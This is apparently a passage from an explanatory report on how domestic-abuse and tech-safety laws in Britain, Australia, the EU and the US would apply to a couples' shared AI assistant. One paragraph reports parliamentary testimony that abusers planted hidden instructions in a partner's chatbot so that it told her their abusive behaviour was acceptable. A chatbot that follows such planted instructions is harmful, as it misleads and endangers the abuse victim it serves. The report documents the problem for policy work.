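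Some requests remain hard to judge. A partner who asks to withdraw half the money from a joint account could be escaping abuse or stealing, so a limit on what either partner can withdraw alone is still needed.

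## What the law requires of companies

Most of the safeguards that abuse researchers recommend are voluntary. Laws on economic abuse mainly punish the abuser, and the few that specify how companies must free a victim from a shared service cover phone lines, cars and household devices. Whether any of these laws applies to AI assistants is largely a matter of interpretation.

### How the law treats the abuser

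England and Wales have no separate offence of economic abuse, but prosecutors can charge it as controlling or coercive behaviour, which carries up to five years in prison. The behaviour must be repeated or continuous and have a serious effect on the victim. The offence used to cover former partners only if they still lived together. Section 68 of the Domestic Abuse Act 2021 removed that condition from 5 April 2023 (Home Office, *Post-legislative scrutiny of the Domestic Abuse Act 2021*, 2026), so a man who moves out and keeps draining the joint account can now be guilty of the offence.

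In Australia, New South Wales has had a coercive control offence since July 2024. It covers current and former partners and expressly includes financial abuse, but prosecutors must prove that the abuser intended to coerce or control. In England, it is enough that the abuser ought to have known what effect the behaviour would have.

A 2024 European Union directive counts economic violence as domestic violence but does not require member states to make it a separate crime. It does require them to criminalise cyberstalking by June 2027, including repeatedly using technology to monitor someone's movements and activities without consent when this is likely to cause serious harm. On one interpretation, a man who has an AI assistant report his partner's card payments to him might be committing this offence.

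Since late November 2026, courts across England and Wales have also been able to issue Domestic Abuse Protection Orders, which cover economic abuse. The Home Office's *Strongest ever protections for domestic abuse victims rolled out* explains that a court can impose any requirement it thinks necessary, such as making an abuser hand over access to his social media accounts. Presumably a court could also make Ben hand over the assistant's account, but the order would bind him and not the company that runs the assistant.

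### How a survivor leaves a shared phone plan

The clearest model for making a company act is the US Congress's *Safe Connections Act of 2022*, which gives survivors a form of unilateral exit from a phone plan they share with an abuser. The detailed rules took effect on 15 July 2024, according to JSI's *Safe Connections Act*. The process has five steps:

1. An adult survivor, or an adult who cares for one, asks the phone company to separate a line. The Act does not require a conviction.
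2. She supplies proof of the abuse. This can be a signed affidavit from a professional such as a doctor, social worker or victim support worker, or an official record such as a police report or protective order.
3. Once the request is complete, the company has two business days to move either her line or the abuser's off the shared plan.
4. The company cannot charge a fee, ask for the account owner's approval or refuse because the account is in arrears. She takes over the monthly cost of her number, but not payments for the phone itself unless she bought it or chooses to keep it.
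5. If the company is going to notify the account owner formally, it must tell her the date.

The account owner can therefore find out that a line has been separated from his plan. AT&T's *Understanding the Safe Connections Act* (2024) says the company will not contact him beforehand, but he gets an alert when it separates the line. A woman who still lives with him needs somewhere to go by then.

The proof is easier to get than a conviction, and a victim can get it without going to the police. But somebody has to vouch for her, which is a problem for the many victims who have told nobody. The Act covers crimes such as domestic violence and stalking, so a woman whose husband rationed her money without committing a crime would probably not qualify.

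The Act also excuses a company that cannot technically or operationally separate the line, but the company must tell her so and suggest alternatives, such as starting a new line.

### California's rules on cars and devices

California has applied the same idea to cars and household devices, with different tests for who may use it.

| | Phone lines (US) | Connected cars (California) | Connected devices (California) |
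|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | An adult survivor or carer | Anyone with legal possession of the car | A survivor, carer or representative |
| Proof of abuse | Affidavit or official record | None | Affidavit or official record |
| Proof about the property | A statement that she uses the line | Title or court order | Document showing exclusive possession or control |
| Deadline | Two business days | Two business days | Two business days |
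| Telling the other person | Allowed, but she must know the date of any formal notice | The law sets no rule on telling him that his access has ended | Forbidden |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1394* (2024) sets the car rules, and drivers have been able to use the cut-off process since July 2025. A court order for sole use takes priority over a title in joint names. Under these rules, the woman whose BMW dealership turned her away could have relied on her title, and the Louisiana woman could have relied on her court order. The Sydney woman who let her partner register her Tesla in his name would probably have needed an order first.

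The car rules require no proof of abuse, so a survivor does not have to describe her marriage to a car company. But a controlling husband who holds the car's title can use the same process to remove his wife from the app.

Legislators also wanted controls inside the car, but carmakers said they could not redesign vehicles in time. An amendment signed on 30 June 2026 kept the two-day cut-off and postponed the other requirements. Under GovBuddy's text of *SB 719* (2026), cars from the 2031 model year must let a driver switch off location tracking from inside. Models from 2027 or earlier must offer this by July 2027, unless it is technologically infeasible.

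The 2024 law would have required new cars to show the driver when someone outside the car had used the app. The amended law requires them to show only whether location tracking is on, so a car need not show a driver that her ex-husband is using the app to change the temperature. This is hard to reconcile with the statement by the amendment's author, in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 719* (2026), that the amendment removed no safety requirement.

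The device rules in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. The company must either end the abuser's access or tell the survivor how to reset the device without a password. A court can fine the company up to $2,500 per violation for each device, and can also fine an abuser who keeps using access he should have lost. The rules exempt devices that are more than ten years old or that the company no longer supports.

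California's family law lists controlling or monitoring a partner's finances as an example of coercive control. A victim of only economic abuse therefore probably has a better chance under the device rules than under the federal phone law. But she has to show exclusive possession or control of the device, which would usually rule out a woman who still shares the home. The same requirement stops an abuser from using the law to shut his partner out of a thermostat they both use.

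### Banks' duties and promises

British banks have a broader obligation under the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, which since 2023 has required financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to their retail customers. The duty doesn't prescribe separate logins or limits on joint accounts, and it is an open question whether a bank breaches it by failing to add a particular safeguard. But a bank would find it hard to argue that it could not foresee the harm, given how much research there is on how abusers empty joint accounts.

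Nicola Sharp-Jeffs told a House of Lords committee that the duty makes financial firms think about prevention in a way that the government does not (Domestic Abuse Act 2021 Committee, *Domestic Abuse Act post-legislative scrutiny*, 2026). She also said that 33 firms, covering 49 brands, had joined the voluntary Financial Abuse Code, which tells banks how to respond consistently to victims. The ombudsman can take good industry practice into account when a customer complains, so the code may influence its decisions even though it isn't law.

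Australia's Banking Code of Practice is firmer because banks that subscribe make it part of their contracts with customers. It commits them to taking extra care with people in vulnerable circumstances, including victims of domestic violence and financial abuse. By contrast, the abuse clauses that many Australian banks have adopted give the bank a right to act against an abusive customer, but generally don't give the victim a right to insist that it does.

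Some recent promises by British ministers concern the state's own systems. The Home Office lists plans to abolish Direct Pay, the child maintenance option in which one parent pays the other directly, and to pilot a form that helps victims explain debts they owe to the government. Inside Housing's *CIH backs cross-party amendment to Social Housing Bill* reports that a 2026 bill would let landlords and courts remove an abuser from a joint social housing tenancy. There is no equivalent procedure for removing an abuser from a joint bank account.

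### What Parliament heard about technology

The legal definition of domestic abuse in England and Wales names economic abuse, but technology-facilitated abuse appears only in the guidance. Jen Reed, head of policy at University College London's Gender and Tech Research Lab, told the Lords committee in May 2026 that, as a result, police and other services treat the abuse as an online safety problem and send victims to complain to a platform. She wants technology-facilitated abuse added to the main definition.

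Baroness Barran, who chaired that session, wondered whether naming every form would give police a checklist of 900 kinds of abuse, a number she admitted was exaggerated. Coercive control already covers much of what Reed described. The Act does name economic abuse, yet Sharp-Jeffs says police often dismiss it as a civil dispute, so better training might achieve more than a longer definition.

Reed also said in evidence that some people had secretly saved instructions in a chatbot their partner used for relationship advice. When the partner asked whether certain behaviour was bad, the chatbot would say that it wasn't. Reed described actual misuse, but she did not say how many cases there were, and her examples did not concern money.

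Sharp-Jeffs pointed out that the definition of economic abuse covers a victim's ability to acquire, use or maintain money and property, but only to "obtain" goods and services. This gap could matter because an assistant is usually a service. If Ben locked Ana out of an assistant she already had, a lawyer might argue that he had not stopped her from obtaining it. She would have a stronger argument if the lockout also cut her off from her money or the heating.

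### Testing the rules on a household assistant

None of these rules was written for assistants that hold both partners' data. FinRegLab (2026), an American non-profit that studies financial technology, said in May that policy for AI agents in personal finance was "still catching up". The answers below are therefore interpretations of these rules and not settled law.

| Rule | Does it cover the assistant? | Does it separate the partners' memories? |
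|---|---|---|
| Safe Connections Act | No, only mobile phone services | No |
| California's car law | Only if the assistant is part of an app provided by or for the carmaker | No, though it stops the removed person from getting new data |
| California's device law | Probably, on a smart speaker; doubtful for a chatbot with no shared device | Not expressly |
| UK Consumer Duty | Yes, if a regulated bank provides it | Only if leaving them together would cause foreseeable harm |
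| UK and Australian bank codes | Probably, if a participating bank provides it | They set no specific procedure |

California's device law comes closest to covering software. It defines a user account as a way to access a connected device "or online service", which seems broad enough to include a chatbot account. But the survivor must also identify a device and prove that it is hers alone to use.

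Suppose Ana and Ben live in California and a court gives her the flat, including a kitchen speaker that runs on Ben's account. She could probably have his access to the speaker cut off. If Ben uses the assistant only on his own laptop, she has no device to name, even if the assistant is reading her bank account. A court could interpret the reference to online services broadly enough to cover this, but the requirement to prove possession of a device supports the narrower reading.

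Even in the speaker's case, the company could choose to tell her how to reset it. A reset would remove Ben from the speaker, but his account might still hold everything the assistant had learned about her.

### Whose memory is it?

A phone company can separate a line because each number has one main user. A single memory stored by an assistant may concern two people, such as "Ana and Ben save £600 a month, and Ana gets paid on the 28th." A company could sort some memories by the login or bank account they came from, but not that one. If legislators copied the phone law's exception for technical difficulty, companies might rely on it whenever a memory concerned both partners.

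California's device law bars the company from giving the abuser data about the survivor after it removes his access. The law does not clearly require the company to erase data already stored in his own account.

British and European data protection law may help more, because it covers software and doesn't depend on who owns the account. Ana could ask the assistant's company to give her a copy of her personal data or delete some of it, even if she had never had a login. The company would normally have a month to answer, compared with two business days under the American laws. It would also have to protect Ben's privacy, and might reasonably refuse to give her his conversations. She might first have to prove that she is the Ana he was writing about.

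In the phone law, Congress also told the regulator to consider making phone companies omit calls to abuse hotlines from the logs that customers see, while keeping them in internal records. An assistant could similarly leave questions about abuse out of a shared history but keep a record of them, so that Ben would not see them and Ana could still recover them as evidence.

### When three companies are involved

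Ana's bank may send her transactions through a data connector to an assistant that a third company runs. If she asks only the bank to stop, the assistant receives no new transactions but keeps its old summaries. If she asks only the assistant's company, the connector may still have permission to fetch her data for another app.

California's device law places its duties on whoever has authority to decide who can use an account, including a third party that manages accounts for somebody else. That might mean the bank for Ana's bank login and the assistant's company for Ben's profile. A connector that only carries data could argue that it has no such authority. Ana would probably have to find out that the connector existed and then contact each company separately. In Britain, the Consumer Duty would bind the bank and probably a regulated connector, but it might not bind the assistant's company.

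Phone resellers face a similar problem because they sell service on networks that other companies own. TLP's *FCC Releases Safe Connections Report and Order* (2023) explains that if a reseller relies on the network owner to separate a line, it should meet its duty through its contract with the owner, so the survivor does not have to find out who owns the network.

A law for assistants could copy this approach. The assistant's company would accept a single request from Ana, and its contracts would require the connector to stop fetching her data and delete its copies. The bank should accept the same request, since she may know the bank's name but not the assistant's. Both would need a way to check her documents without telling Ben. This would be extra work for a small company, but phone resellers already have to do it.
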